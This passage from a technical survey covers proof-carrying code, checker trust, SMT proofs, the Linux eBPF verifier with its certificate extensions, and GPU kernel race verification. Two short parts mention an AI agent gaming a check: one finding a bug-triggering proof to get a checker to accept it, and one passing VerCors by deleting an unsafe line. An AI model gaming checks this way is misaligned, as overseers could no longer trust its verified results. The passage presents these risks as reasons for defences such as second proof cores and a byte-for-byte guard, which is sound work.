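The Princeton checker accepts machine code for the Sparc, a processor from Sun Microsystems, together with a proof. Appel and colleagues tried to make the trusted part as small as possible and ended up with 2,668 lines:

| Part | Language | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of logic | LF | 135 |
| Arithmetic | LF | 160 |
| How the Sparc encodes instructions | LF | 460 |
| What each instruction does | LF | 1,005 |
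| Definition of safety | LF | 105 |
| Parser for the definitions above | C | 428 |
| Type checking and comparison of terms | C | 167 |
| Storing proofs as graphs | C | 111 |
| Main program, input/output, error messages | C | 97 |

Appel and colleagues gave up some convenience to keep the checker small. The checker calls no library functions except one that reads input and one that exits, because an attacker could exploit a library bug. The definitions spell out every type, since the algorithm that would fill in missing types takes about 5,000 lines. The checker does include a parser, because without it a reviewer would have to read the definitions as 22,270 numbered graph nodes. It also has 55 lines of built-in arithmetic for 32-bit numbers, so that a fact such as 10 + 2 = 12 doesn't need its own proof.

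A C compiler could still insert a flaw into the checker. But the compiled checker has about 3,900 instructions, and Appel and colleagues point out that a patient person could read them all. Nobody could read all the instructions in a Java virtual machine.

The extra work falls on the producer. The checker was tested on a collection of lemmas intended for proofs about real Sparc programs. Written out in full, the collection has 287,285 lines, more than 100 times as many as the trusted code, and the checker took about 10 seconds to check it on a 1 GHz Pentium III. People wrote the underlying lemmas by hand, and a full-scale system needs about a thousand fairly complex typing rules. Necula's architecture requires much less work from a producer, which helps explain why it was the first of the two to handle large Java programs.

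More than half of the trusted lines describe the Sparc. A second, independently written proof checker would not catch an error in this description, because it would check the same wrong statement. Appel and colleagues suggest testing the description by deriving a simulator from it and comparing the simulator's runs with the chip's, or by comparing the decoding rules with a disassembler. The same problem arises for GPUs, whose machine code is much less well documented.

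### Shorter proofs need a larger checker

Part of a proof's bulk is repetition, such as the six copies of F in the LF proof of F ⟹ (F ∧ F):

```
impi F (F ∧ F) (λu : pf F. andi F F u u)
```

Here `impi` is the rule for proving an implication, `andi` is the rule for proving a conjunction, and u stands for the assumed proof of F. For a conjunction of n copies of F, the proof contains between roughly n log n and n²/2 copies, depending on how the conjunction is nested. Necula's *implicit LF* replaces the copies with placeholders:

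```
impi * * (λu : *. andi * * u u)
```

The checker already has the formula to be proved, F ⟹ (F ∧ F), because the consumer computed it. It matches this formula against the conclusion of `impi` to fill in the first two placeholders. Their values determine the type of u and the formula that `andi` must prove, F ∧ F, which is used to fill in the remaining placeholders. The checker doesn't need to check the type of a term that it copied from its own formula, so the shorter proof is also faster to check.

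*Oracle-based checking*, which Necula developed with Shree Rahul, removes even the names of the rules. The consumer runs a small theorem prover that works backwards from the goal. Whenever more than one rule could apply, the prover reads which one to use from a string of bits, the *oracle*, that comes with the program.

For example, suppose the goal is the packet filter's rd(r1 ⊕ 8) and two clauses of the precondition allow reads, one for the packet and one for the scratch area. The prover needs one bit to choose between them. If the bit selects the packet, matching r1 ⊕ i with r1 ⊕ 8 gives i = 8 without any more bits. The prover then has to show that 8 < r2. If four rules could prove an inequality, it reads two more bits to choose one, but if only one rule applies, it reads none. A wrong bit leads the prover to a goal that it cannot prove, and the consumer rejects the program. A wrong bit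 cannot lead to a false conclusion, because the prover applies only rules that the policy permits.

Necula (2001), in *Oracle-Based Checking of Untrusted Software*, reported that oracles for compiled Java programs were 15% of the size of the machine code and less than a tenth of the size of the corresponding proofs. The technique worked for Java programs of up to 100,000 lines. Necula's ratio implies that the proofs were larger than the machine code, whereas Colby and colleagues had earlier reported proofs of 10 to 40% of the code size and expected oracles to reduce this to 5 to 10%. Larger programs may account for the difference, since repetition makes proofs grow faster than code. A later extension of oracles to a richer logic reduced proof size by a factor of at least 70, and by almost 700 for larger proofs.

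Both techniques move work back into the trusted code, so Appel and colleagues rejected them for their minimal checker and instead stored each repeated expression only once. Wu, Appel and Stump then shortened proofs without having to trust the typing rules, in *Foundational Proof Checkers with Small Witnesses*. The producer first sends the rules with full foundational proofs, which the consumer checks once. Each program then needs only a short certificate that refers to those rules. The interpreter for the rules added 366 lines of C. *A Gradual Approach to a More Trustworthy, Yet Scalable, Proof-Carrying Code* (2002) has the same goal but keeps the original architecture and adds a formal proof that its rules are sound.

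### What a Lean proof asks the consumer to trust

Recent proofs about GPU kernels mostly use Lean, whose core checks proofs by checking types, as the LF checker does. Lean's type theory is much richer than LF. It includes data types such as lists and trees, and the core can evaluate functions on them while it checks a proof. These features make proofs shorter, but they also make the core larger, at several thousand lines of C++.

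Most Lean libraries add three standard axioms, one of which is the axiom of choice. A producer can add others, including false ones, in a single line. Lean's command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and a consumer should read that list before accepting the theorem. The list also shows whether the proof relies on `sorry`, a keyword that stands in for a missing proof, or `native_decide`, a tactic that compiles a test to machine code, runs it and accepts the result. Using `native_decide` adds Lean's compiler to the trusted computing base.

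A Lean file can also run programs while Lean processes it, and a malicious file can insert a theorem into Lean's records without sending it through the core. The tool lean4checker guards against this by sending the recorded theorems through the core. Other programmers have written separate cores, including lean4lean in Lean and nanoda in Rust. To get a false theorem past two cores, a producer would need a bug that both share. Re-checking cannot show that the theorem is the one the consumer needs, so the consumer should write the statement and all the definitions it uses, and accept only the proof from the producer.

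The proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq, has had about one critical bug per year on average, according to a 2020 estimate by some of its developers. In a bug discovered in 2015, an evaluator inside Coq that existed only to speed up checking confused different cases of a data type if the type had more than 256 of them. If two different cases count as equal, a contradiction follows, and from a contradiction one can prove anything.

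Such bugs rarely affect mathematicians, who have no reason to write a type with hundreds of cases just to mislead the checker. Appel and colleagues had used Twelf, the standard LF system, for several years without seeing it accept an invalid proof, but they had not tested it with deliberate attacks. In proof-carrying code, the producer can study the checker and look for a proof that triggers a bug. An AI agent rewarded whenever the checker accepts could find such a proof without anyone intending an attack. A second core is therefore more valuable for machine-written proofs than for human-written ones.

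### Why a solver's answer is weaker than a proof

Many program verifiers use an SMT solver instead of a proof assistant. VerCors, for example, a verifier that can handle GPU kernels, relies on one. The solver looks for values that make a formula true, so the verifier gives it the opposite of the verification condition and hopes that no such values exist. For the summing program's read of a[i], the question is whether numbers i and n can satisfy all of these at once:

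0 ≤ i,  i ≤ n,  i < n,  and (i < 0 or i ≥ n)

If the solver answers "satisfiable", it can supply the values, and anyone can check them by substituting them into the formula. If it answers "unsatisfiable", the program is safe, but a consumer can't check that answer alone. To accept it, the consumer has to trust the whole solver, which is typically hundreds of thousands of lines of code that developers keep changing to make it faster. In 2020, researchers tested two leading solvers, Z3 and CVC4, on randomly altered formulas and found dozens of cases in which a solver gave the wrong answer.

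With a proof, the consumer doesn't have to run a solver again. Doing so would repeat the whole search, and a different version may run out of time on a formula that the original solved. In the example, the proof splits the last condition into two cases, i < 0 and i ≥ n. The first contradicts 0 ≤ i. For the second, the proof lists i < n and n ≤ i as the inequalities to add. Their sum is i + n < n + i, which is impossible. With more inequalities, the solver records what to multiply each one by before adding. Finding the multipliers can take a long search, but the checker only has to do the arithmetic.

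This approach is most mature for SAT solvers, which handle formulas whose variables are all true or false. They have a common proof format, DRAT, and their annual competition has used independent checkers since 2014. If the proof also includes hints about which earlier steps each new step uses, the checker becomes simple enough to verify formally. The SMT solver cvc5 can write proofs in several formats, including Alethe and LFSC. LFSC builds on the logical framework that Necula and Lee used, adding small programs that carry out routine steps. Aaron Stump, a co-author of the Princeton checker, helped design LFSC. A proposal for Linux would put a small checker for solver proofs inside the operating-system kernel.

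Proof files can be enormous. In 2016, a SAT solver's proof of a theorem about Pythagorean triples took up 200 terabytes. SMT solvers also simplify a formula in many ways before searching, and a complete proof has to justify each simplification. If a proof format allows unjustified steps, the checker has to either trust them or reject the proof.

A complete SMT proof establishes only the formula. The tool that derived the formula from the program remains in the trusted computing base, as Necula's condition generator did. A proof assistant can remove the need to trust this tool if it also contains a model of the machine and a proof that the formula implies safety on that model. Lean's `bv_decide` tactic can prove the formula itself when it concerns fixed-width integers. A SAT solver searches for a proof, and a checker that Lean's developers proved correct in Lean confirms the result. Lean runs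 this checker as compiled code for speed, so the consumer must again trust a compiler.

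## Load-time checking in operating systems today

Full proofs of the kind Necula and Lee shipped did not come into general use. Widely used systems instead run a checker that analyses the code as it loads, and they require at most a few annotations from the producer.

Java virtual machines and WebAssembly engines require code to include type information, which they check at load time. A Java compiler attaches a *stack map* to each method, which lists the types of the variables and temporary values at every point where a jump can land. These types are invariants because they must be right however the program reaches that point. The virtual machine reads the method once from top to bottom, checking that each instruction fits the current types and that the types at every jump match those listed at its target. Before stack maps, it had to infer the types by repeating the analysis until nothing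 changed. WebAssembly, the bytecode format that browsers run, has no arbitrary jumps, and each block of code declares the types it takes and returns, so one pass is enough there too. Ordinary compilers can produce such certificates with almost no extra work. But the types can't express that an index is smaller than an array's length, so both systems still enforce memory bounds at run time.

### How the eBPF verifier follows a program

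eBPF does the packet filter's job of 1996 on a much larger scale. It lets users add small programs to a running Linux system for networking, tracing and security, and research systems now run eBPF programs on GPUs too. A process submits the program as bytecode through a system call. The *verifier*, an analyser inside the operating-system kernel, checks that the program is memory-safe and that it terminates. A just-in-time (JIT) compiler then translates the bytecode into machine code. The producer ships no proof.

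Necula and Lee's condition generator walks backwards through a program and leaves a formula for the producer to prove. The eBPF verifier walks forwards and has to reach a verdict by itself. For each register it keeps a lowest and a highest possible value, and a *tristate number*, which marks each bit as 0, 1 or unknown. Suppose a program uses one byte of a packet to look up an entry in a table of 512 bytes. The notes on the right are what the verifier records:

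```
1  r0 = 0
2  r1 = one byte of the packet    r1 in [0, 255]
3  if r1 > 63 jump to 7           no jump: r1 in [0, 63]
4  r1 = r1 * 8                    r1 in [0, 504], last three bits 0
5  r2 = table + r1                r2 = table + [0, 504]
6  r0 = the 8 bytes at r2         last byte read: at most 511
7  return
```

The read in line 6 is safe because 504 + 8 is no more than 512. If line 3 compared r1 with 64 instead, the range in line 4 would reach 512, and the verifier would reject the program.

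At a branch, the verifier follows both outcomes, each with its own ranges. Twenty branches in a row could give about a million paths, the same doubling that could make Necula and Lee's formulas very large. The verifier therefore *prunes* paths. If the program was safe from line 5 onwards with r1 anywhere in [0, 504], it is also safe with r1 in [0, 80], so the verifier does not need to check that part again. As *BPF loop verification with scalar evolution* explains, the verifier follows an ordinary loop one iteration at a time until it reaches an exit condition. It does not use a loop invariant. If it processes a million instructions in total without finishing, it rejects the program.

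Unlike Necula and Lee's system, which checks machine code, the eBPF verifier checks bytecode, so a bug in the JIT compiler could make a verified program unsafe. Linux's developers keep the JIT compiler simple for this reason, which makes eBPF programs slower. Across 27 small benchmarks described in a talk proposal for the Linux Plumbers Conference (2026), eBPF code ran 1.7 to 2.1 times slower than the same code compiled natively.

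### Growth and security bugs

Early BPF strictly limited program length and, like the policy of 1996, allowed no loops (Alden, *A possible path for cancelable BPF programs*, 2025). Users wanted more, and the verifier grew with each feature. The Linux Plumbers Conference's *Making Sense of State Pruning* (2025) traces this growth in pruning alone. The developers added pruning in September 2014, three days after the first version of the verifier. It works better if the verifier ignores registers that the program won't read again, so in 2017 they added an analysis to find them. In 2019 they added another to track which registers' exact values matter. In 2025 they reworked the analysis of unused data twice, once for registers and once for stack memory.

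Nelson, Wang and Torlak (2021), in *A proof-carrying approach to building correct and flexible in-kernel verifiers*, put the eBPF verifier's main file at about 10,000 lines. In April 2026 Alexei Starovoitov, who maintains eBPF, split the file into several, moving about 2,450 lines into one of the new files. According to his *Merge branch 'bpf-split-verifier-c'*, the main file still had 20,000 lines after the split and was harder to split further.

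All of this code belongs to the trusted computing base, and eBPF programs run inside the operating-system kernel. The typical security bug is a range that is too narrow. In the example above, if the verifier recorded r1 as at most 63 when it could be 200, line 6 could read from offset 1,600 of a 512-byte table. In one such bug, disclosed in 2021, the verifier computed wrong ranges after 32-bit AND, OR and XOR operations. In a 2017 bug, the verifier and the running program extended a 32-bit constant to 64 bits in different ways. The verifier therefore treated a comparison as having only one possible outcome and did not check the other branch, which the program then took. An ordinary user could exploit either bug to take over the machine. Many Linux distributions have since restricted eBPF to privileged users.

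The verifier is hard to verify because its code changes in every release, and *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) found that nobody had yet done so comprehensively. The tool Agni covers one part, the range analysis. It translates the analysis's C code into formulas, and an SMT solver checks that the ranges always contain the true values. The verifier's developers now run Agni as part of their automatic tests.

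### A bound that the analysis loses

The verifier also rejects many safe programs, mainly because it tracks each register separately and forgets how registers relate to one another. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, give an example that packs two stack traces into a buffer of 800 bytes. The *helper function* get_stack, a service that Linux offers to eBPF programs, writes at most the given number of bytes and returns how many it wrote, or a negative error code. In simplified form:

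```
usize = get_stack(buffer, 800)
if usize < 0: return
ksize = get_stack(buffer + usize, 800 - usize)
```

The second call starts where the first trace ended and may fill only the remaining space. Its last possible byte is therefore always at the end of the buffer, since usize + (800 − usize) = 800. The verifier records that the starting offset is in [0, 800] and that the length is in [0, 800]. It adds the two ranges:

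[0, 800] + [0, 800] = [0, 1600]

Since 1,600 is more than 800, the checker rejects the program. A length of 800 is possible only when the offset is 0, but two separate ranges cannot express this.

After such a rejection, programmers usually rewrite the code until it passes. The error messages are little help. Zheng, Ji and colleagues reproduced 235 rejections in *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026). They point out that a message reports where the verifier stopped, which may be far from where it lost the fact it needed.

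One remedy is a richer analysis that tracks relations between registers, but this would make the verifier slower and larger. Another is to move checks from the verifier to the compiler or to run time. Rex, a framework for extending Linux, has programmers write in safe Rust, with run-time support for properties such as termination, so the consumer has to trust Rust's compiler and runtime. *Approximation Enforced Execution of Untrusted Linux Kernel Extensions* (Sun and Su, 2025) enforces the results of the analysis at run time. Its prototype reduces the trusted code by a factor of 4.5 and slows programs by 1.2% on average.

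### Asking user space for a proof

Hao Sun and Zhendong Su brought proofs back in *Prove It to the Kernel* (2025). Their system, the eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF), leaves the verifier as it is until a safety check fails. Only then does it ask for a proof, which comes from *user space*, the ordinary processes outside the operating-system kernel. For the stack-trace program, BCF works as follows:

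1. The verifier goes back from the failed check to the instructions that determined the offset and the length.
2. It replays them with a symbol s for the unknown result of the first call. It records exact expressions instead of ranges, so the offset is s and the length is 800 − s.
3. It writes down a formula stating that the program reaches this point and the check fails: (0 ≤ s ≤ 800) ∧ (s + (800 − s) > 800).
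4. It pauses and sends the formula to user space, where the solver cvc5 looks for a proof that no value of s makes it true.
5. A proof checker inside the operating-system kernel checks the answer. If the proof is valid, the verifier continues with the corrected bound.

The core of the proof is short. Subtracting s is the same as adding −s, so s + (800 − s) equals 800, even if the arithmetic wraps around. The formula then requires 800 > 800, which is false. The complete certificate has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. Twenty of the steps only show that the offset is still s after the program extends it from 32 to 64 bits and cuts it back.

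Sun submitted the design to Linux's developers in November 2025. The cover letter, Sun's *[PATCH RFC 00/17] bpf* (2025), gives an example of a different kind of loss. A program shifts a 32-bit number right by 31 places, copying its sign bit into every position, so the result is either 0 or −1. A bitwise AND with −134 then gives 0 or −134. A later branch requires the value to be −136, so no run can take it. The verifier still follows the branch because its tristate number tracks each unknown bit separately and doesn't record that all the bits were equal after the shift. It then finds an uninitialized register on the impossible path and rejects the program. The proof that the path is impossible has 715 steps and 17,244 bytes.

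With BCF, Linux accepted 403 (79%) of 512 programs that its verifier had rejected. The proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, and the largest took up to about 3 seconds to check, but Cai and colleagues measured checking times of 12 to 13 microseconds for 98.6% of the certificates in their own tests. The proof checker has about 5,000 lines and 50 rules.

The 512 programs are a reasonable sample of real code, but they come from fewer than 512 sources. Starovoitov asked why Sun's repository held about 1,500 files, many of which failed in similar ways. Sun replied that the full set has 1,588 files, many of them compiled from the same source under different settings. For the 512, Sun kept one file for each distinct course of the verifier's analysis. The result is almost the same on the full set, where Cai and colleagues found that Linux with BCF loads 1,226 of the 1,588 files, or 77%.

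Adoption has been slow. Starovoitov (2025) prefaced those questions with "This is not a review yet", and also asked which gaps in the verifier the proofs were filling. If most rejections have a few common causes, a few additions to the verifier could fix them without any proofs. Sun had only a rough list of error types. A year later, Cai and colleagues were still testing BCF as patches to a pre-release version of Linux 6.19.

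The same Rutgers group has also built a version closer to the original idea, described in *Proof-Carrying BPF* by Cai and Nagarakatte. Its compiler uses a copy of the verifier to predict which checks will fail and stores the proofs in the program file, so the computer that loads the program does not have to run the solver, unlike in BCF. The copy has to match the target's verifier closely, because a proof is valid only for the exact formula that the operating-system kernel builds. An update to the verifier could therefore make an old proof useless, but not dangerous.

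### Thirteen bugs in 5,000 lines

The case for BCF depends on its checker being easier to get right than the verifier. Sun argues that it is, because a new field in the verifier's state affects every instruction and the pruning logic, whereas each proof rule stands alone, so the checker's complexity is the sum of its rules. That makes the checker easier to review, but Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in it when they tried to prove it correct.

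Two rules accepted any equation at all without checking it. Valid proofs used these rules often, and 7.2% of the proof steps in one set of test files went unchecked. Other bugs let the checker read through null pointers or write past the end of an array. Several rules were simply false for fixed-width numbers. One of them simplifies a comparison between two products with a common factor:

y·a < x·a  becomes  y ≠ x, a ≠ 0, and (y < x exactly when a > 0)

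The rule is correct for ordinary integers but fails for signed 8-bit numbers. Take y = 64, x = 0 and a = 2. The product 64·2 wraps around to −128, which is less than 0, so the left side is true. The right side is false because 64 < 0 is false while 2 > 0 is true. Cai and colleagues used the rule to build a 13-step certificate that proves any formula, even a false one, and Linux with BCF's checker accepted it. Necula's arithmetic rules carried the same risk, and League had found a comparable error in the rules of Special J.

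Their replacement, Keel, accepts the same certificates and has its own machine-checked proof. They first wrote the checker as a function in Lean and proved that it accepts a certificate only if no values satisfy the formula. They then rewrote it in a small subset of C that they had modelled in Lean, and proved that this version agrees with the Lean function, makes no memory errors and frees all the memory it allocates. A short program prints the result as C code for Linux. Keel also limits time and memory, each in proportion to the size of the input, and rejects any certificate that exceeds either limit, so an attacker can't stall the machine with a huge proof.

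The proof connecting the two versions has 52,398 lines, and the proof about time and memory has 12,863. Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini 4 Argon helped write both under the researchers' direction. This help makes proofs of this size more practical, since few developers would write 65,000 lines by hand to verify a 5,000-line checker. The consumer still has to trust the model of C, the printing program and the C compiler.

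Keel is also 1.3 times as fast as BCF's checker overall, mainly because it stores each expression only once, as the Princeton checker did, and can then compare two expressions by comparing their index numbers. Keel loads the same 1,226 files as BCF, so closing the holes lost none of the programs that BCF had gained.

### Replacing the analyser

BCF and Keel make the verifier more precise but do not make it smaller. Linux would keep its 20,000-line verifier file and add the checker. It would also change about 1,400 lines of the verifier to trace instructions back and build the formulas. Those lines are trusted too, as Necula's condition generator was.

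To remove the analysis from the trusted code, the producer has to certify the whole program. Nelson and colleagues tried this in 2021 with general proofs in Lean. According to Cai and colleagues, the proofs were very large and the project ended. Later designs ship less evidence with the program. *A Flow-Sensitive Refinement Type System for Verifying eBPF Programs* (Hamza and Zavalia, 2025) returns to types, which a user-space tool infers and a smaller checker confirms. In *VEP* (2025), programmers annotate their C code, and the compiler carries the annotations down to the bytecode, where a checker uses them.

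*Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026) proposes certificates that contain loop invariants, pointer bounds and relations between values, with a fixed set of reasoning steps for checking them. As in Necula's design, the checker only confirms the invariants, so it doesn't have to step through every loop iteration. Early experiments suggest that this works particularly well on larger programs, where the existing verifier has to explore many paths. The prototype covers only part of eBPF. Sun has outlined a similar extension of BCF, in which user space would supply the possible states at each loop and junction and the verifier would confirm them in a single pass, much as a Java virtual machine does with a stack map.

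An analyser in the trusted computing base has a practical advantage over all of these designs: it can accept any compiler's output without a certificate, so programmers don't need to know about proofs. But the trusted code grows whenever users want another kind of program accepted, while a proof checker can stay nearly fixed. In theory BCF's checker needs only two rules, and the other 48 make proofs shorter. When Cai and colleagues added 13 rules to Keel, they wrote 633 lines of Lean and changed none of the C functions. With a proof checker, however, the producer has to search for the proof, and a safe program fails to load if the solver doesn't find one.

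Some of the growth comes from the policy, so it would remain even with a perfect checker. Linux keeps adding helper functions, and someone has to specify which arguments each one accepts and what it does to memory. *Kernel extension verification is untenable* (2023) argues that developers already use helper functions to get around the verifier's limits, and that its guarantees don't cover these functions. Fink considers it a central design problem to create a policy that producer and checker can share and that keeps up with changes in Linux.

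## Proving that a GPU kernel is memory-safe and free of data races

Linux's eBPF policy grows with every new helper function, but a policy for GPU kernels can stay short. For every input that the precondition allows, each access must stay inside the kernel's arrays or the block's own shared memory, and no two threads may race. Three more rules complete the policy:

- Every address is a multiple of the number of bytes that the instruction transfers. A thread that loads 16 bytes at once needs an address divisible by 16.
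- No index calculation overflows, meaning that every result fits into its integer type.
- If one thread of a block reaches a barrier, all of them do.

Overflow needs its own rule because an index that wraps around can fall within the array's bounds but refer to the wrong element. CUDA, NVIDIA's language for kernels, also leaves signed overflow undefined, as C++ does, so a compiler may assume it never happens.

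### A kernel for 1,000 elements

Suppose a kernel doubles each of 1,000 numbers of 4 bytes, using blocks of 256 threads. Three blocks would cover only 768 elements, so the host code launches four, with 1,024 threads in total. Thread t of block b handles element i:

```
i = 256*b + t
if i < 1000:
    y[i] = 2 * x[i]
```

The condition for both accesses is:

(0 ≤ b < 4 and 0 ≤ t < 256 and i = 256b + t and i < 1000) ⟹ 0 ≤ i < 1000

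The guard i < 1000 gives the upper bound, and i can't be negative because b and t aren't. Without the guard, one can prove only that i ≤ 256·3 + 255 = 1,023. A solver looking for a counterexample could return b = 3 and t = 232, which gives i = 1,000, one past the last element. Threads 232 to 255 of block 3 would read and write outside the arrays.

The other rules have short proofs. The addresses are x + 4i and y + 4i, so they are aligned if both arrays start at multiples of 4. No index exceeds 1,023, so nothing overflows. To rule out write races, suppose two threads write the same cell of y. Then 256b + t = 256b′ + t′, so 256(b − b′) = t′ − t. The right side lies between −255 and 255, where the only multiple of 256 is 0, so b = b′ and t = t′, which means the two threads are the same. The precondition must also state that x and y do not overlap, because if y started one cell after x, thread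 5 would write the cell that thread 6 reads.

This kernel has no barrier because its threads never exchange data. In the next one, each thread puts its element into s, an array of 256 cells in shared memory, and then takes its neighbour's:

```
i = 256*b + t
if i < 1000: s[t] = x[i]
else:        s[t] = 0
barrier
if i < 1000: y[i] = s[(t + 1) % 256]
```

The symbol % stands for the remainder after division, so thread 255 reads cell 0. Before the barrier, each thread writes only its own cell of s, and after it, the threads only read s. Without the barrier, thread 0 could read s[1] before thread 1 has written it. The threads of a warp execute instructions together, but that doesn't prevent such races, because thread 31 reads a cell that thread 32 writes, and thread 32 is in the next warp.

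The barrier must also be outside the `if` statements. If it were inside the last one, only 232 of block 3's 256 threads would reach it, and CUDA leaves the kernel's behaviour undefined in that case. In *The Design and Implementation of a Verification Technique for GPU Kernels*, Betts, Chong and colleagues (2014) ran a small kernel whose threads reach a barrier in different iterations of nested loops. They got four different results on chips from NVIDIA, AMD, ARM and Intel.

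Experts also write code with data races. *SuperCollider* (Stephenson, Damani and colleagues, 2026) exposed over 90 races in libraries and benchmark programs, and one in the CUDA Programming Guide. Its tool monitors kernels as they run and can't detect all races. A proof has to cover every input and every order in which the threads might run.

### Checking two arbitrary threads

Even this small kernel's 1,024 threads can interleave in far too many ways to examine one by one. But a race involves only two threads, and so does a barrier fault, in which one thread reaches the barrier and another thread of the same block doesn't. Betts and colleagues' tool, GPUVerify, therefore analyses two different threads whose numbers are left unspecified. A proof about them covers all 523,776 pairs.

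GPUVerify turns the kernel into a sequential program in which both threads execute each statement. If a thread's `if` condition is false, the statement has no effect for that thread. The program records which addresses each thread has read and written, and after each access it tests whether one thread has written to an address that the other has read or written. At a barrier, if the threads are in the same block, the program tests that they are both active or both inactive, then clears their records. If they are in different blocks, it keeps their records until the end, because a barrier doesn't synchronize blocks. A verification-condition generator translates the program and its tests into logical formulas, which the SMT solver Z3 checks. If the barrier is missing from the exchange kernel, Z3 can return threads 0 and 1 of the same block as a counterexample.

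One order of execution is enough because, without a race, neither thread can affect what the other reads between barriers. But the remaining 1,022 threads also write to memory, and the two threads might use those values as indices. GPUVerify therefore assumes almost nothing about what memory contains. In the cruder of its two settings, every read returns an arbitrary value. In the finer one, memory has arbitrary contents after each barrier, but the contents are the same for both threads. The difference matters for a write to y[s[0] + t], where s[0] is an offset that all threads of a block share. In the cruder setting the two threads can read different values of s[0] and so might write to the same cell, which can't happen if they read the same value.

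Betts and colleagues proved that this reduction is sound. If a real execution ends in a race between two threads, the reduced program has an execution in which each "arbitrary" value is the one memory really held. In that execution, the two threads take the same steps and hit the same race. So if the reduced program has no failing execution, neither does the kernel. But the reduced program can fail even when the kernel can't, so GPUVerify can raise false alarms. For example, a binary search kernel is free of races only if its input array is sorted, so the researchers had to add that as an assumption.

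The GPUVerify team evaluated the tool on 162 kernels from AMD, NVIDIA and Microsoft samples and from a commercial benchmark suite. It verified 132 of them in under 10 seconds each, and the slowest, a Fourier transform, took 27 minutes. To get these results, the team had left out 19 kernels with features that the tool couldn't handle, written some loop invariants by hand and repaired several kernels. In a better test of what the tool could do alone, an earlier version verified 49 of 70 AMD kernels that the team had not used for tuning, although it looked only for races within a block.

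One of the reported races, in an AMD kernel for finding shortest paths, occurs only if the sum of two extremely large inputs overflows. Contacts at AMD called this a false alarm, and the researchers suppressed it by assuming that the addition never overflows.

### Permissions that change hands at a barrier

The verifier VerCors examines a single arbitrary thread. It uses a method that Huisman and Mihelčić adapted to GPUs in *Specification and Verification of GPGPU Programs using Permission-Based Separation Logic*. Each memory cell has a permission of size 1, which the threads can divide. A thread needs the whole permission to write to the cell, but any positive fraction is enough to read it. If one thread can write to the cell, no other thread can read or write it, so a race is impossible.

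The host code hands the kernel permissions for its arrays, and the kernel's annotations specify how the threads divide them. Threads can exchange permissions only at a barrier. For the exchange kernel, the annotations for s are:

```
before the barrier, thread t holds   1 on s[t]
after the barrier, thread t holds    ½ on s[(t + 1) % 256]
```

VerCors checks that each access by thread t has the permission it needs and that the threads' shares of each cell never add up to more than 1. Here each cell has one writer before the barrier and one reader with a share of ½ after it, so both checks succeed.

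Without the barrier, thread t still holds only s[t] when it reads its neighbour's cell, and the proof fails at that line. Giving each thread an extra ½ permission on its neighbour's cell from the start wouldn't fix this, because the shares of every cell would then add up to 1½ and VerCors would reject the division. Huisman and Mihelčić work through both failures on a kernel of nearly the same design. The same permissions also rule out out-of-bounds accesses, because the kernel can't receive permission for a cell outside its arrays.

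As long as a thread holds a permission for a cell, no other thread can change the cell's value. The proof can therefore use that value, whereas GPUVerify has to treat it as arbitrary. Permissions are therefore also suitable for proofs about what a kernel computes, but somebody has to write the annotations for every kernel and every barrier.

A programming language can remove much of this work by building a similar rule into its types. Rust lets a piece of data have either one writer or several readers at a time, and its compiler rejects programs that break the rule. *Fearless Concurrency on the GPU* (2026) proves that every kernel written in the safe part of cuTile Rust, a version of Rust for GPUs, is free of data races, so individual kernels don't need their own proofs. However, the theorem doesn't cover the many kernels that people and AI agents write in CUDA, and the consumer has to trust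 that the compiler enforces the rule.

### Facts that only the host code contains

Some kernels are safe only because of how the host code launches them. Kaldi, a speech recognition toolkit, launches certain kernels only on square matrices. Other programs launch a kernel with a single block. *Towards an Accurate GPU Data Race Detector* (2026) points out that an analysis ignoring these facts may report races that can't happen. Its tool, HGRD, extracts them from the host code before it analyzes the kernel.

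Zhao and Hua's *SHARD* lets programmers state a kernel's requirements as annotations, such as that the number of threads equals the number of elements, and checks the launch against them. It also checks three common memory functions for errors such as copying in the wrong direction. On 16 sample programs, SHARD found every fault that Zhao and Hua had planted, including six in host code that GPUVerify missed. It also verified thread safety for 8 of 10 small test programs, compared with GPUVerify's 6. The tests were small, and the annotations were handwritten. Even for a kernel that only increments a counter, the programmer must describe a state machine that assigns each thread a ticket and proves that no thread uses two.

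### Agents that write the annotations

*ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2025) uses an AI agent to write the annotations. The agent received 100 kernels that Claude Sonnet 4 had written for the simplest level of KernelBench, a collection of PyTorch programs for which a model has to write equivalent CUDA kernels. The agent added preconditions, permissions and loop invariants, ran VerCors, and revised its annotations when the check failed. VerCors accepted 74 of the 100 kernels, at an average of about 3 minutes each.

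The agent needed a lot of instruction because there is little public VerCors code for a model to learn from. With no instructions, or with only a manual and examples of repaired errors, it verified no kernels. With ten worked examples, it verified 13. To reach the full result, it needed a guide that it wrote and extended as it succeeded. In the guide, it sorted kernels into families with typical patterns of memory access.

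In 9 of the 26 failures, the agent didn't find the right permissions, for instance because a kernel looked up its indices in another array. In the other 17, the annotations seemed reasonable, but the Z3 solver couldn't complete the proof, often because it had to multiply unknown thread numbers. For one kernel, Z3 completed the proof when the researchers deleted two terms from a long sum, although every read in the original sum was in bounds. They got the full version to verify by adding a hint that limited which facts the solver could consider.

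ProofWright's main example of a bug that tests miss is a kernel by GPT-4.1 that applies the sigmoid function to n numbers. Each thread handles four numbers, so up to three are left over if n isn't a multiple of 4. Going by the published code, different blocks can write the same leftover cells only if each block has one or two threads, because block 1 starts on the leftovers one block size further along than block 0. Hardly anyone would launch the kernel that way. The proof fails because this race is possible, but a fixed block size in the precondition would be enough to repair the proof.

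The kernels in this experiment were simple. VerCors did not yet understand tensor-core instructions, which multiply small matrices in hardware, or several other features that fast kernels depend on. In November 2026 a team from NVIDIA and Stanford, Chatterjee, Ibn Zaid and colleagues (2026), in *KernelArmor*, added many of them in about 20,600 lines of changes. Their system works in four steps:

1. A parser looks for constructs that VerCors can't handle and rewrites the rest of the CUDA code into a form that it can read.
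2. An agent based on GPT-6 Astra adds annotations as comments.
3. A guard removes the comments and confirms that the remaining code matches the parser's output byte for byte. Otherwise an agent could pass the check by deleting an unsafe line.
4. VerCors checks the annotated program. If the check fails, the agent tries again, up to 12 times in the main experiments.

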